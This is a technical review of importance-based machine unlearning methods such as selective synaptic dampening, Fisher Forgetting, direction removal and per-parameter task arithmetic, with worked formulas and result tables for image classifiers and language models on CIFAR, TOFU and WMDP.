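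The prediction tends to be more accurate for smaller edits. If dampening multiplies a weight $w_i$ by a factor $\beta$, the weight changes by $(1-\beta)w_i$, and the predicted increase in loss near a minimum is $(1-\beta)^2$ times the increase from deleting the weight. Halving $w_1$ should raise the loss by a quarter of 2, or 0.5, and it does in both versions of the model.

### When a rough ranking is enough

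One reason to use approximate scores is that they take less computation. The exact Fisher needs a separate gradient for every possible answer, which is manageable with two classes but impractical for a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each position. Reusing the running average of squared gradients that optimizers such as Adam already keep takes even less computation. *Fishers for Free* (2025) substituted this average for the Fisher information in EWC, and both worked significantly better than weighting all parameters equally.

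Some shortcuts save little computing time, though. In van de Ven's test, the sampled and empirical versions took the same time because each needs one gradient per example. Sampling the label from the model adds almost no computation and avoids the empirical Fisher's bias. Computing the exact score on 500 examples was about as fast as the batched version, and van de Ven recommends using fewer examples before compromising on the formula.

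The ranking also only has to be roughly right. Optimal Brain Damage ignores all interactions between weights, yet it far outperformed random deletion. In Benzing's tests, Memory Aware Synapses, the Fisher information and the square root of the Fisher information scored within a point of each other despite their different formulas. In continual learning, a poor estimate makes the penalty for changing a weight somewhat too strong or too weak, and the network can adapt as it trains on the next task.

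That tolerance may not carry over to unlearning. Pruning removes the lowest-scoring weights, where the predicted changes are small and the Taylor expansion is most reliable, and is usually followed by retraining. Dampening changes many high-scoring weights at once, and no later training repairs a shared weight that the ranking placed on the wrong side of the threshold.

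## Dampening tested on image classifiers

Image classifiers are useful for testing how often dampening damages shared weights, because they are small enough to retrain for comparison. Most of the experiments use ResNet-18, which has about eleven million weights. Foster and colleagues could retrain one without a class of images in half an hour, so they compared each edited network with the retrained network it was meant to imitate.

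### Fisher Forgetting

The oldest of these methods adds random noise to the weights. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, wanted to protect against an attacker who can read the weights as well as the outputs. After the edit, the weights should look as if the network had never seen the forget set. Enough noise on every weight achieves this but ruins the network, so they looked for the noise that hides the most for a given rise in the loss on the retain set. They assumed that the loss is quadratic near the trained weights, and that the gap between these and the retrained weights is about equally large in every direction. The solution then depends only on the curvature of the loss on the retain set. With the diagonal Fisher information standing in for curvature, the edit is

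$$w_i' = w_i + c\,F_{r,i}^{-1/4}\,n_i,$$

where $F_{r,i}$ is the Fisher information of weight $i$ on the retain set, $n_i$ is a random draw from a bell curve with variance 1, and $c$ sets how much accuracy to give up for more forgetting.

A weight that is one-sixteenth as important as another gets twice as much noise. Every weight gets some noise, and the forget set affects the formula only by being left out of $F_{r,i}$. The theory also requires moving the weights toward those of the retrained network, but Golatkar and colleagues dropped that step because the diagonal Fisher information proved too crude for it. The method therefore relies on the original and retrained weights already being close.

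Dampening partly worked in their experiments. They pretrained a small network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, trained it further on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and then tried to make it forget 100 images of one class. The original network made no errors on those images, while the edited network misclassified 23.3% of them, close to the 19.3% for a network retrained without them. But the edit also raised the error on the retained training images from zero to 8.0%, and the error on new images from 14.4% to 19.8%, compared with 14.6% after retraining.

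The method did far worse when Foster and colleagues used it to remove the "rocket" class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the other 99 classes fell to 1.2%, about the level of guessing. The edit took about eight hours (28,744 seconds), sixteen times as long as retraining. Part of the difference may be due to pretraining, which Golatkar and colleagues had relied on to keep the original and retrained weights close. They had named forgetting without pretraining as an open problem.

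### Selective synaptic dampening step by step

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which Foster and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves most weights alone. It starts by computing the average squared gradient of each weight over the whole training set, $F_{D,i}$. When a deletion request arrives, it computes the same average over the forget set, $F_{f,i}$, and selects the weights for which

$$F_{f,i} > \alpha\,F_{D,i}.$$

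It then multiplies each selected weight by

$$\beta_i = \min\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{F_{D,i}}{F_{f,i}},\ 1\right).$$

The more specialized a weight is, the more it shrinks. A larger $\lambda$ makes the weights shrink less, and the cap of 1 keeps them from growing. The comparison uses the full training set because the retain set changes with every request. The compute-heavy calculation therefore happens only once, and the model's owner can then delete the training data and keep only the scores.

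Foster and colleagues used $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$ for all their ResNet-18 experiments on the CIFAR data sets. Here is what these settings do to three weights that all start at 0.40:

| Weight | Forget-set score | Full-data score | Ratio | Factor | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.05 | 9 | none | 0.40 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.005 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.004 |

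Weights A and B have similar scores, but A keeps its full size while B shrinks by 92%. The difference between B and C matters much less, because both end up close to zero.

A selected weight has a ratio above $\alpha$, so dampening multiplies it by a factor below $\lambda/\alpha$, which is 0.1 here, and removes more than 90% of its size. Near a minimum, the predicted rise in loss is then more than $0.9^2$, or 81%, of the rise from deleting the weight. Foster and colleagues introduced the factor because pruning treats a weight just over the threshold the same as one far above it, but at these settings the factor makes little difference. The transition would be gradual only if $\lambda$ were about as large as $\alpha$, so that the factor started near 1 at the threshold. In their experiments on faces, Foster and colleagues used an even smaller $\lambda/\alpha$, with $\alpha = 50$ and $\lambda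 = 0.1$, which removes at least 99.8% of each selected weight. Their results are therefore mostly evidence about pruning the selected weights.

### A limit on the importance ratio

Comparing the forget set with the full data has another consequence, because the full data include the forget set. If the forget set makes up a share $p$ of the training examples and every example counts equally, then

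$$F_{D,i} = p\,F_{f,i} + (1-p)\,F_{r,i} \ \ge\ p\,F_{f,i},$$

so the ratio $F_{f,i}/F_{D,i}$ can never exceed $1/p$. Each class in CIFAR-10 is a tenth of the data. The ratio for a whole class is therefore at most 10, and a threshold of 10 selects nothing, even if the other nine classes don't use a weight at all.

For smaller forget sets, the threshold is stricter than it looks. Rearranging the selection rule gives

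$$\frac{F_{f,i}}{F_{r,i}} > \frac{\alpha(1-p)}{1-\alpha p}.$$

With $\alpha = 10$, a weight must matter 11 times as much to the forget set as to the retain set when the forget set is 1% of the data, and 19 times as much when it is 5%. Foster and colleagues stayed below the limit by using forget sets of at most 5%. Very small requests are also well within it. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10 to remove single records, for which the largest possible ratio of forget-set importance to full-data importance is the number of records in the data set.

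The limit holds for the published formula but not for the published code. In *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) found that the code averages the gradients within each batch before squaring them, a shortcut that van de Ven criticized in continual learning. Suppose a weight has a gradient of 1 on every forget-set example and 0 on all others, and the forget set is a tenth of the data. If each example's gradient is squared before averaging, the weight scores 1 on the forget set and 0.1 on the full data, a ratio of 10. If the gradients are averaged first, the forget-set score is still 1, but the average gradient in a large batch from the full data is about 0.1, which gives a score of about 0.01 and a ratio close to 100. A threshold of 10 can therefore select many weights in one implementation and none in another.

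### Results on whole classes and parts of classes

The best-known SSD result is the removal of the rocket class from the CIFAR-100 network. The edit changed about 190,000 weights, or 1.7% of the total. The whole run took about 120 seconds, but the edit itself took about nine. The rest was spent loading the network and computing the test scores.

The harder "sea" test uses CIFAR-20, which sorts the same photographs into 20 broad classes. Sea is only part of one class, so forgetting it should not reduce accuracy on sea images to zero. The table also includes two methods that train the network further: Bad Teacher trains it to imitate an incompetent network on the forget set, and Amnesiac trains it on random wrong labels for those images. All figures are percentages, and membership is the share of forget-set images that the inference test labels as training data.

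| Forget set and measure | Original | Retrained | SSD | Bad Teacher | Amnesiac |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket: retain accuracy | 76.3 | 72.8 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| Rocket: forget accuracy | 80.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rocket: membership | 93.4 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0 | 29.6 |
| Sea: retain accuracy | 82.4 | 81.3 | 81.7 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Sea: forget accuracy | 96.3 | 91.5 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 46.8 |
| Sea: membership | 90.8 | 52.1 | 21.8 | 0 | 4.5 |

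On rockets, SSD came close to the retrained network on every measure. Its retain accuracy was higher, but the original network was even more accurate on the remaining classes and SSD left most of it unchanged, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that SSD is better. Bad Teacher took about as long and did about as well. On the sea images, SSD removed too much, although the other two methods were further from the retrained network on the membership test.

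Foster and colleagues also used rocket, along with a broad class of vehicles, to choose $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ in an automatic search of 50 trials. The remaining classes are a fairer test, and their results vary widely. When SSD removed mushrooms, the network kept 75.6% accuracy on the other classes and matched the retrained network's membership score of 0.2%. When it removed the "baby" class, accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.4% to 44.1%. Doubling $\alpha$ to 20 raised it to 73.0% with the class still fully forgotten, but someone handling a real request would have to notice the damage and search for a better setting. When babies were part of a broader class of people, the retrained network recognized 80% of them and the SSD network recognized 9%.

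SSD could also remove too little from a Vision Transformer, a different type of network with 85 million weights. It was supposed to remove the whole lamp and electrical device classes, but the network kept 37% accuracy on lamps and 54% on electrical devices. On the sea images, the network's membership score was 82% after SSD, compared with 66% after retraining and 88% for the original network.

The test on 100 random CIFAR-10 images gives little evidence for or against SSD. The ResNet-18 edited with SSD scored 93.6% on the deleted images, close to the retrained model's 94.1%. But the original model scored 95.3%, so it was close to the retrained model too. SSD also lowered accuracy on the retained images by two points on average.

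*Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening* (2024) addresses the tuning problem by recalculating $\alpha$ for each request and fixing $\lambda$ at 1. It applies this version to the image benchmarks and to a data set of supply-chain records, where the task is to remove the effect of entry errors.

### Scoring without labels

SSD needs the correct label of every image because it computes its score from the loss. To remove this requirement, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024), in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, replaced the Fisher information with the Memory Aware Synapses score, which measures how strongly each weight affects the size of the network's output. They kept the rest of the procedure the same. Their intended user is a model owner who wants to remove the influence of a catalogue of copyrighted images without knowing whether the model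 trained on them or under what label.

The label-free version did at least as well as the original SSD in several tests. It removed the lamp class from the Vision Transformer completely, whereas SSD left 37% accuracy on it. When lamps were part of a broader class, the retrained ResNet-18 recognized 23% of them, compared with 7% for the label-free version and none for SSD.

The threshold means something different here. Benzing's work suggests that this score is roughly proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, so a ratio of 10 would correspond to a Fisher ratio of about 100. Foster and colleagues also tested how much the choice of threshold matters when removing rockets from the CIFAR-100 network:

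| $\alpha$ | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 74.7% | 0% |
| 10 | 75.7% | 0% |
| 25 | 76.1% | 0% |
| 50 | 76.3% | 71.9% |

Settings from 5 to 25 work well, but at 50 the network still recognizes most rockets. An owner who picks a high setting to protect the model could therefore remove almost nothing.

*UnAct* (2026) goes further and doesn't use gradients either, only the activations from running the forget-set images through the network. It describes SSD as unreliable when there are few forget-set images, because SSD's forget-set score is then an average over very few gradients.

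### Repeating the tests on newly trained networks

Foster and colleagues ran SSD once per task, because the method involves no random choices and should always give the same result on the same network. Their results don't show whether it would do as well on another network trained the same way. For each of their image tasks, Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 ResNet-18 networks from different random starting points, called training seeds, and ran each unlearning method ten times on every network.

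More runs on the same network cannot make up for having only one. With $I$ networks and $J$ runs on each, the variance of the average result is

$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ is the variance between networks and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ the variance between runs on one network. Increasing $J$ shrinks only the last term.

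SSD's results varied widely between networks. When it removed whole classes with the published code, the variance in retain accuracy averaged 120, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The variance was much higher for some classes than for others. For Bad Teacher and for random relabelling, it was at most 0.05. Lanyon and colleagues estimate that measuring SSD's retain accuracy to a 95% confidence interval one point wide would take nearly 2,000 trained networks on average, compared with about two for either of the other methods. Small differences between SSD and other methods on a single network therefore mean little. The collapse on the baby class may have been partly bad luck with that network.

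The published code also gave different results on the same network, because it shuffles the images into new batches each time. Lanyon and colleagues made the method deterministic by correcting the code to square each example's gradient separately. For parts of classes, the variance between networks in retain accuracy then fell from 23 to 0.6, but the variance in forget accuracy rose from 6 to 295. They kept the threshold $\alpha$ at 10. If the corrected ratios are generally smaller, as the batch example suggests, that threshold would select too few weights in some networks, which would barely forget. The corrected method needs its own tuning before anyone can judge it fairly.

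The label-free version was steadier. When it removed whole classes, the variance in its retain accuracy averaged 11 with the published code and 0.06 with the corrected code. It removed the class consistently with both versions of the code.

### Protecting the neighbours of a forgotten class

SSD treats all retained data alike, although a weight that helps recognize dogs is more likely to help recognize wolves than pizzas. *Unlearning in Cross-Modal Retrieval via Prior-Prototype Guided Partitioned Dampening* (Lu, Li and Qian, 2026) takes this into account for models that find images matching a text and texts matching an image. These models turn each image or text into a short binary code and look for similar codes. One photograph can have several labels, such as "beach" and "sunset", so classes overlap more than in an ordinary classifier.

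Their method averages the model's codes for each class and finds the retained classes closest to the forgotten one. It then computes three importance scores for each weight, on the forget set, on these neighbours and on the retained data. Weights that pass an SSD-style threshold fall into two groups. "Buffer" weights also matter to the neighbours, and the method multiplies them by

$$w_i = \min\!\left(\left(\lambda\,\frac{F_{r,i}}{F_{f,i}}\right)^2,\ \lambda_{\max}\right).$$

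The method multiplies the others, called "core" weights, by $-\gamma w_i$, which reverses their sign. The factor $\gamma$ is the square of the ratio between the forgotten class's average distance to the more distant classes and its average distance to its neighbours. If the distant classes are twice as far away as the neighbours, $\gamma$ is 4. Squaring the importance ratio makes the edit harsher than SSD at the same $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, a buffer weight with a ratio of 12 shrinks to 0.7% of its size, compared with 8.3% under SSD. A core weight with the same ratio and $\gamma = 4$ ends up at −2.8% of its original value, so both edits are still close to pruning.

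Lu and colleagues removed "dog" from models trained on two image collections, COCO and Flickr25K. They measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when the relevant items appear near the top of the results. On COCO, their method's scores on the retained classes differed from the original model's by an average of 0.7 points, while SSD's differed by 2.1. On dogs, their method's score differed from the retrained model's by 4.6 points, and SSD's by 6.6.

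The Flickr25K results look less favourable if the retrained model is also the standard for retained classes. On those classes, the retrained model averaged about 87, the original model 81, the new method 74 and SSD 71. Lu and colleagues tuned the new method's four settings separately for each data set, so the results don't show how it would do on an untuned request. In a test on COCO with eight forgotten classes (10% of all the labels), overall precision dropped by about 6%.

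### Removing directions instead of weights

Dampening relies on specialized weights, but a network may instead represent a class by a combination of many activations, with every individual weight serving other classes too. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, edit such combinations directly. Their method, DAMP, needs no gradients. At each of five stages in the network, it averages the activations for every class. It then takes the average for the forgotten class and subtracts whatever part of it some combination of the retained averages can reproduce. The remainder, scaled to length 1, is a direction $q$ that belongs to the forgotten class alone. The edit makes the next layer less sensitive to it:

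$$W' = W\,(I - a\,qq^\top),$$

where $W$ is the layer's weight matrix, $I$ is the identity matrix and $a$ is the strength of the edit.

Suppose a layer has two inputs, one output, and weights of 2 and 1. If the average input is (0.8, −0.6) for the retained class and (1.4, 0.2) for the forgotten one, the layer outputs 1 for the first average and 3 for the second. The part of the forgotten average that is perpendicular to the retained average is (0.6, 0.8). Removing this direction at full strength changes the weights to 0.8 and −0.6. The layer now outputs 1 for both averages, so the output for the retained average is unchanged. An edit that only shrinks the weights could not make both outputs 1, because the second weight has to become negative.

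DAMP makes larger edits in later stages, because early layers tend to detect edges and textures that all classes share. The strength of each edit is the stage's position divided by five, multiplied by a measure of how well a simple classifier can tell the forgotten class from the others at that stage. *FiCABU* (2025), a version of SSD for small devices, also adjusts its dampening to layer depth.

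In Hatami and colleagues' tests on ResNet-18, DAMP and SSD both removed single CIFAR-100 classes completely, but DAMP did much less damage to the other classes. Accuracy on those classes was 59.3% after DAMP and 31.9% after SSD, compared with 59.7% for the original network. The SSD figure is surprisingly low, because Foster and colleagues lost only a few points on most classes of the same data set, even though their threshold of 10 was looser than the 25 that Hatami and colleagues list. SalUn, which trains only the weights with large forget-set gradients, did just as badly on these networks, so the networks may be part of the reason. On two other types of network, SSD stayed close to the original when removing single classes.

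The experiments used one training seed, which is a weak basis for comparison because SSD's results vary so much between networks. When DAMP removed 5% of the classes in Tiny ImageNet from a five-layer network, retain accuracy fell from 54.8% to 34.7%, while SSD caused no such loss. DAMP's formula sets the strength automatically, but Hatami and colleagues raised it by hand in some experiments.

The difference between the methods was larger when Hatami and colleagues removed nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from the five-layer network, one after another. After the second request, the SSD network still recognized 42% of the images in the class it had just been told to forget. By the end, it recognized 54% of the images in the nine forgotten classes and only 56% in the one remaining class. DAMP matched retraining, with 0% recognized in the forgotten classes and 100% in the remaining one. Foster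 and colleagues had warned that SSD can handle only a limited number of requests before the damage adds up. A fixed threshold may also become harder to meet, because each remaining class makes up a growing share of the remaining data. Random relabelling, which trains the network further, also failed. The network began to recognize earlier classes again, and by the end it recognized 78% of the forgotten images.

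### What accuracy and membership scores miss

A network can score perfectly on these tests while its weights still contain everything it learned about the forgotten class. Hatami and colleagues tested logit masking, which sets the forgotten class's score to minus infinity whenever the network makes a prediction and leaves the weights unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the masked five-layer network had 90.9% retain accuracy and 0% forget accuracy, compared with 90.7% and 0% for the retrained network. Judged by accuracy alone, masking would rank among the best unlearning methods.

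Weight edits can have a similar effect. The last layer of a classifier adds a constant bias to the score of each class. Lowering the bias of one class is enough to stop the network from predicting it, even if the earlier layers still recognize it. Hatami and colleagues found that several methods greatly lowered this bias but left the class easy to distinguish in the hidden layers. But a low bias doesn't prove that the forgetting is superficial, since retraining without the class also lowers it.

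To look beyond the network's outputs, they trained simple classifiers on its hidden activations. Their selectivity score is the drop in how well such a classifier separates forgotten from retained images, minus the drop in how well another one tells the retained classes apart. On the five-layer network, the existing methods, including SSD, had weak, near-zero or negative selectivity, and DAMP came closer to retraining. The comparison with retraining is essential because a network never trained on frogs may still separate frogs from ships using features it learned from other animals. The score would miss information encoded in a form too complicated for a simple classifier to read.

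Golatkar and colleagues had already looked for hidden information by training the edited networks on the forget set again and timing how fast they relearned it. Networks edited with gradient ascent or random labels seemed to have forgotten a CIFAR-10 class, with errors of 100% and 88% on it, but they relearned it quickly. After Fisher Forgetting, relearning took longer, closer to the time needed by a network that had never seen the class. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) examines another approach, which is to alter the forgotten images slightly and see whether the network still responds to them.

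SSD can stop a network from predicting a class like rockets by changing 1.7% of its weights. Those weights may hold what the network learned about rockets, or they may only carry that information to the output. Foster and colleagues did not dampen an equal number of randomly chosen weights for comparison, so we can't tell from their results how much of the effect depended on which weights they chose.

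## Importance methods and gradient-based unlearning compared in language models

Retraining a large language model without the forget set usually takes too much computing, so the comparisons with a retrained model that are available for image classifiers are rare here. Researchers instead train the unwanted material into a finished model first, as TOFU does with fictitious authors, or aim for lower scores on questions about the material, as WMDP does. Some of the tested methods, such as selective synaptic dampening (SSD), edit the model without further training, while others use importance scores to guide gradient-based unlearning. The guided methods are easier to judge because researchers can run the same training with and without the scores.

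### Removing neurons without training

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, score neurons instead of weights. A neuron produces one number for each token, its activation, which is close to zero most of the time. They take a neuron's average distance from zero on a data set as its importance there, and compare the two sets:

$$\text{Score}(n)=\frac{I_f(n)}{I_r(n)+\epsilon},\qquad I(n)=\frac1N\sum_{d=1}^{N}|z_n(d)|,$$

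where $z_n(d)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on token $d$ and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on computer code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6. The procedure deletes the 2% of neurons with the highest scores by setting their weights to zero, recomputes the scores in the damaged model, and repeats. Recomputing matters because other parts of a network can take over the work of a deleted part. The method needs no gradients, but it measures how active a neuron is, which may differ from how much the output depends on it.

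Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove coding ability while keeping performance on general text. In the largest of Meta's OPT models they tested, with 6.7 billion weights, accuracy at predicting the next token fell by about 80% on code and 20% on general text. When the drop on general text was limited to 5%, the drop on code was only about 35%. Removing only Python while keeping other programming languages worked less well.

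The separation also depended on the model. In a smaller OPT model, deleting neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, produced a gap of up to 59.6 points between the accuracy lost on code and on general text. The gap was 28.4 points for neurons in the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. In Pythia, a model of similar size, the figures were 46.2 and 46.6. OPT was trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, and Pythia was not. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make neurons more redundant, but they now suspect that it makes them more specialized. This is still a guess, because the two models differ in other ways too.

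In a later test, Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, used selective pruning as a baseline on four models with 2 to 70 billion weights. It could remove school mathematics and keep Python, but trying to remove Python and keep mathematics led to nonsense output even when only 0.01% of the neurons were deleted. Li and colleagues think the two skills share neurons. In one of their models, neurons that responded strongly to programming keywords also responded to numbers. The narrow retain set may have contributed, since a score based on mathematics problems cannot protect abilities that those problems don't use.

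Li and colleagues propose two methods that do not change the weights. Neuron Adjust shifts activations while the model runs, from values typical of the unwanted skill toward values typical of the retained one. Key Space Detection checks whether the activations in a feed-forward layer fall inside a box around the forget-set average, and if so replaces the answer with a notice that the query is invalid. In most tests, Key Space Detection reduced the unwanted skill by more than 80% and other abilities by less than 10%. But the skill stays in the weights because the method only filters answers, and anyone who has the weights can turn the filter off.

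DEPN, a 2023 method for removing private information, also deletes neurons. Li and colleagues describe its score as a cumulative gradient for the private text, so the score estimates a neuron's effect on the output and not just its activity. They did not test DEPN.

There is little evidence on how neuron deletion compares with training. Pochinkov and Schoots compare their pruning method with task arithmetic, which fine-tunes a copy of the model on toxic text and then subtracts the resulting change in the weights. In GPT-2 Large, pruning reduced the share of toxic comments from 3.5% to 0.3%, and task arithmetic reduced it from 4.8% to 0.8%. The starting values differ because the task arithmetic figures come from another paper, which made its own measurements, so the comparison cannot show which method is better. None of the papers discussed here compares selective pruning or DEPN with GradDiff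 or NPO on TOFU or WMDP.

### Using importance to steer training

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, use a score to decide which weights unlearning may change. They derive it from a hypothetical edit: someone alters one weight, and the model then readjusts to keep the retain loss as low as possible. To first order, the forget loss changes in proportion to

$$S_i = w_i\,g_{f,i}-\frac{1}{\gamma}\,g_{r,i}\,g_{f,i},$$

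where $g_{f,i}$ and $g_{r,i}$ are the gradients of the forget and retain losses for weight $i$. The first term is SNIP's weight times gradient. The second accounts for the readjustment, with a single constant $\gamma$ standing in for the curvature of the retain loss at every weight. WAGLE ranks the weights by the absolute value of this score, puts the top ones in a mask, and runs an ordinary unlearning method on the masked weights only.

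The value of $\gamma$ largely determines what the mask selects. Jia and colleagues set it to one millionth for TOFU and WMDP. For a weight of 0.02 with a forget gradient of 0.001 and a retain gradient of 0.0001, the first term is then 0.00002 and the second is 0.1, which is 5,000 times larger. At this setting the score is nearly proportional to the product of the two gradients, so WAGLE ranks weights that matter greatly to both sets high, rather than singling out weights that only the forget set needs. SSD's ratio would reject those weights as shared.

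MemFlex, from *To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024), chooses whole modules to train, such as one weight matrix in one layer. For both the forget set and the retain set, it replaces the answers with random ones, computes the gradient, and averages over five such replacements. It then trains only the modules whose forget gradient is large and points in a sufficiently different direction from their retain gradient.

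FILA, a 2025 method, uses importance only to choose a starting point for training. It builds on low-rank adapters, which freeze a weight matrix $W_0$ and train a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank-16 adapters, this reduces the trainable values from about 16.8 million to 131,072. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (Xiao, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes how FILA divides each weight's Fisher information on the forget set by that on the retain set, then initializes $BA$ to approximate the part of $W_0$ where this ratio is highest. Its successor, VILA, corrects the importance score for cases where the average gradient isn't zero.

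Xiao and colleagues object to any method that selects weights by Fisher information. They argue from superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using each neuron and weight for several of them. If so, few weights belong to the forget set alone, and those that score high for it may be just as necessary for the retain set or for abilities that neither set covers. Combinations of activations may still be separable even when single weights are not, and the same reasoning led Hatami and colleagues to edit directions in image classifiers.

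Their method, ReGLU, starts the adapters from activations. It records a layer's outputs on both sets and forms

$$C=(1-\beta)\,C_f-\beta\,C_r,$$

where $C_f$ and $C_r$ measure how strongly the outputs on each set extend in every direction, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the retain set. The directions with the largest values in $C$ are strong on the forget set and weak on the retain set. The adapters start out acting only along these, and an extra penalty during training discourages them from acting along the main retain-set directions.

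### Per-parameter task arithmetic, worked through for one weight

Task arithmetic can also remove a forget set. The researcher fine-tunes a copy of the original model on the forget set alone and subtracts the resulting change from the model that learned everything. In TOFU, though, some of that change is useful for the retained authors too, and subtracting it in full damages them. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, therefore scale the subtraction separately for each weight. Their method, PerTA, computes

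$$w_i' = w_i^{\text{full}} - m_i\left(w_i^{\text{forget}}-w_i^{\text{orig}}\right),\qquad m_i=\frac{|g_{f,i}|^{\tau}}{|g_{f,i}|^{\tau}+|g_{r,i}|^{\tau}}.$$

The version called PerTA-grad uses $\tau=1$, and PerTA-fisher uses $\tau=2$.

Suppose a weight was 0.30 in the original model and 0.36 after training on all the authors. In the copy trained on the forget set alone, it is 0.34, so the change to subtract is 0.04. Its forget gradient is 0.2 and its retain gradient is 0.6, so it matters more for the retained authors. Plain task arithmetic subtracts the whole change and leaves 0.32. PerTA-grad multiplies the change by 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and leaves 0.35. PerTA-fisher multiplies it by 0.04/0.40, or 0.1, and leaves 0.356. If the two gradients were swapped, the factors would be 0.75 and 0.9, and the new values 0.33 and 0.324.

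PerTA-fisher scales the subtraction for each weight by a factor that depends on the same kind of ratio SSD uses. If $R$ is the squared forget gradient divided by the squared retain gradient, the factor is $R/(1+R)$. A weight with a ratio of 9 gets 90% of the subtraction, whereas SSD with a threshold of 10 would leave it unchanged. The factor changes smoothly with $R$, and the edit subtracts an estimate of what the model learned instead of shrinking the weight toward zero as SSD does.

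PerTA-fisher's score is only loosely a Fisher score. In the published procedure, Cai and colleagues square the average gradient of a whole data set, so opposite gradients cancel, as they do in the batched version that van de Ven criticized. They also compute the gradients in the original model, which has learned neither set. PerTA requires a copy of the model from before it learned the unwanted material. The owner of a fine-tuned model has one, but usually no such copy exists for material learned during the main training run.

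### Results on the same benchmark

WAGLE's best results are on WMDP. The table gives accuracy in percent for Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights. MMLU tests general knowledge. Guessing gives a score of 25% on all three tests.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.9 | 44.0 | 58.2 |
| GradDiff | 33.9 | 34.8 | 44.6 |
| GradDiff with WAGLE | 32.2 | 30.4 | 55.3 |
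| NPO | 33.2 | 29.4 | 37.5 |
| NPO with WAGLE | 30.2 | 29.2 | 50.3 |

On WMDP, the mask slightly increased forgetting with both methods and preserved 11 to 13 more points of general knowledge. The gains on TOFU were smaller. With NPO, the average utility score rose from 0.56 to 0.62, while the forgetting score hardly changed (0.958 to 0.960). With GradDiff, forgetting rose from 0.516 to 0.535 and utility from 0.812 to 0.813. Jia and colleagues also tried masks of the weights that pruning methods would keep. NPO produced very little forgetting with these masks, so a bad choice of weights can spoil unlearning. They tested random masks only on TOFU, so the large gain on WMDP might come partly from training fewer weights, regardless of which ones.

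FILA's results are mixed. Xiao and colleagues tuned every method and considered only versions of the model that kept at least 95% of its general ability. They trained with GradDiff and with the inverted hinge loss, which lowers the probability of the correct token relative to the most likely alternative and has a lower limit, unlike the loss used in gradient ascent. The TOFU columns show forget quality, the logarithm of a p-value from a test that compares the edited model with the retrained one, where zero is ideal. The WMDP column shows average accuracy on biology and cybersecurity, where lower is better.

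| Method | TOFU, Phi-1.5 | TOFU, Llama-2-7B | WMDP, Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −10.3 | −11.3 | 54.6% |
| GradDiff | −10.3 | −10.1 | 47.7% |
| GradDiff with FILA | −7.5 | −9.7 | 50.2% |
| GradDiff with VILA | −9.3 | −10.3 | 38.1% |
| GradDiff with ReGLU | −7.3 | −8.9 | 35.1% |
| Hinge loss | −8.4 | −11.3 | 47.2% |
| Hinge loss with FILA | −7.4 | −6.9 | 48.8% |
| Hinge loss with VILA | −7.8 | −7.2 | 51.0% |
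| Hinge loss with ReGLU | −4.4 | −2.4 | 41.4% |

FILA improves on plain training in every TOFU column but does worse on WMDP with either loss. The TOFU improvements are also less impressive than they look, because the test easily distinguishes the edited model from the retrained one at a score of either −7.5 or −10.3.

ReGLU has the best average in every comparison. This is consistent with the superposition argument but doesn't confirm it, because Xiao and colleagues offer the argument as a hypothesis and don't measure how many concepts each weight serves. ReGLU also has a penalty that FILA and VILA lack. With GradDiff on WMDP, ReGLU's starting point without that penalty reached 39.9%, slightly worse than VILA's 38.1% (lower is better), so a Fisher score with a better correction did as well there as a score based on activations.

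PerTA has the strongest results of any importance method on TOFU. Its results are averages over forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10%, for a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Extraction strength should be close to the retrained model's on both sets.

| Method | Forget quality | Utility | Extraction, forget set | Extraction, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | −11.8 | 0.599 | 0.726 | 0.737 |
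| Retrained model | 0 | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.748 |
| GradDiff | −8.7 | 0.491 | 0.112 | 0.295 |
| NPO with retain training | −3.5 | 0.493 | 0.122 | 0.316 |
| Plain task arithmetic | −6.2 | 0.495 | 0.059 | 0.207 |
| PerTA-grad | −0.7 | 0.556 | 0.072 | 0.376 |
| PerTA-fisher | −0.9 | 0.562 | 0.080 | 0.414 |

PerTA beats the gradient-based methods in every column, but its better version loses over 40% of the extraction strength on the retained authors, while the retrained model keeps all of it. Results were similar for a model with 3 billion weights, where PerTA-fisher scored 0.613, NPO with retain training scored 0.415 and the retrained model scored 0.887. Cai and colleagues did not include RMU or SimNPO in this comparison.

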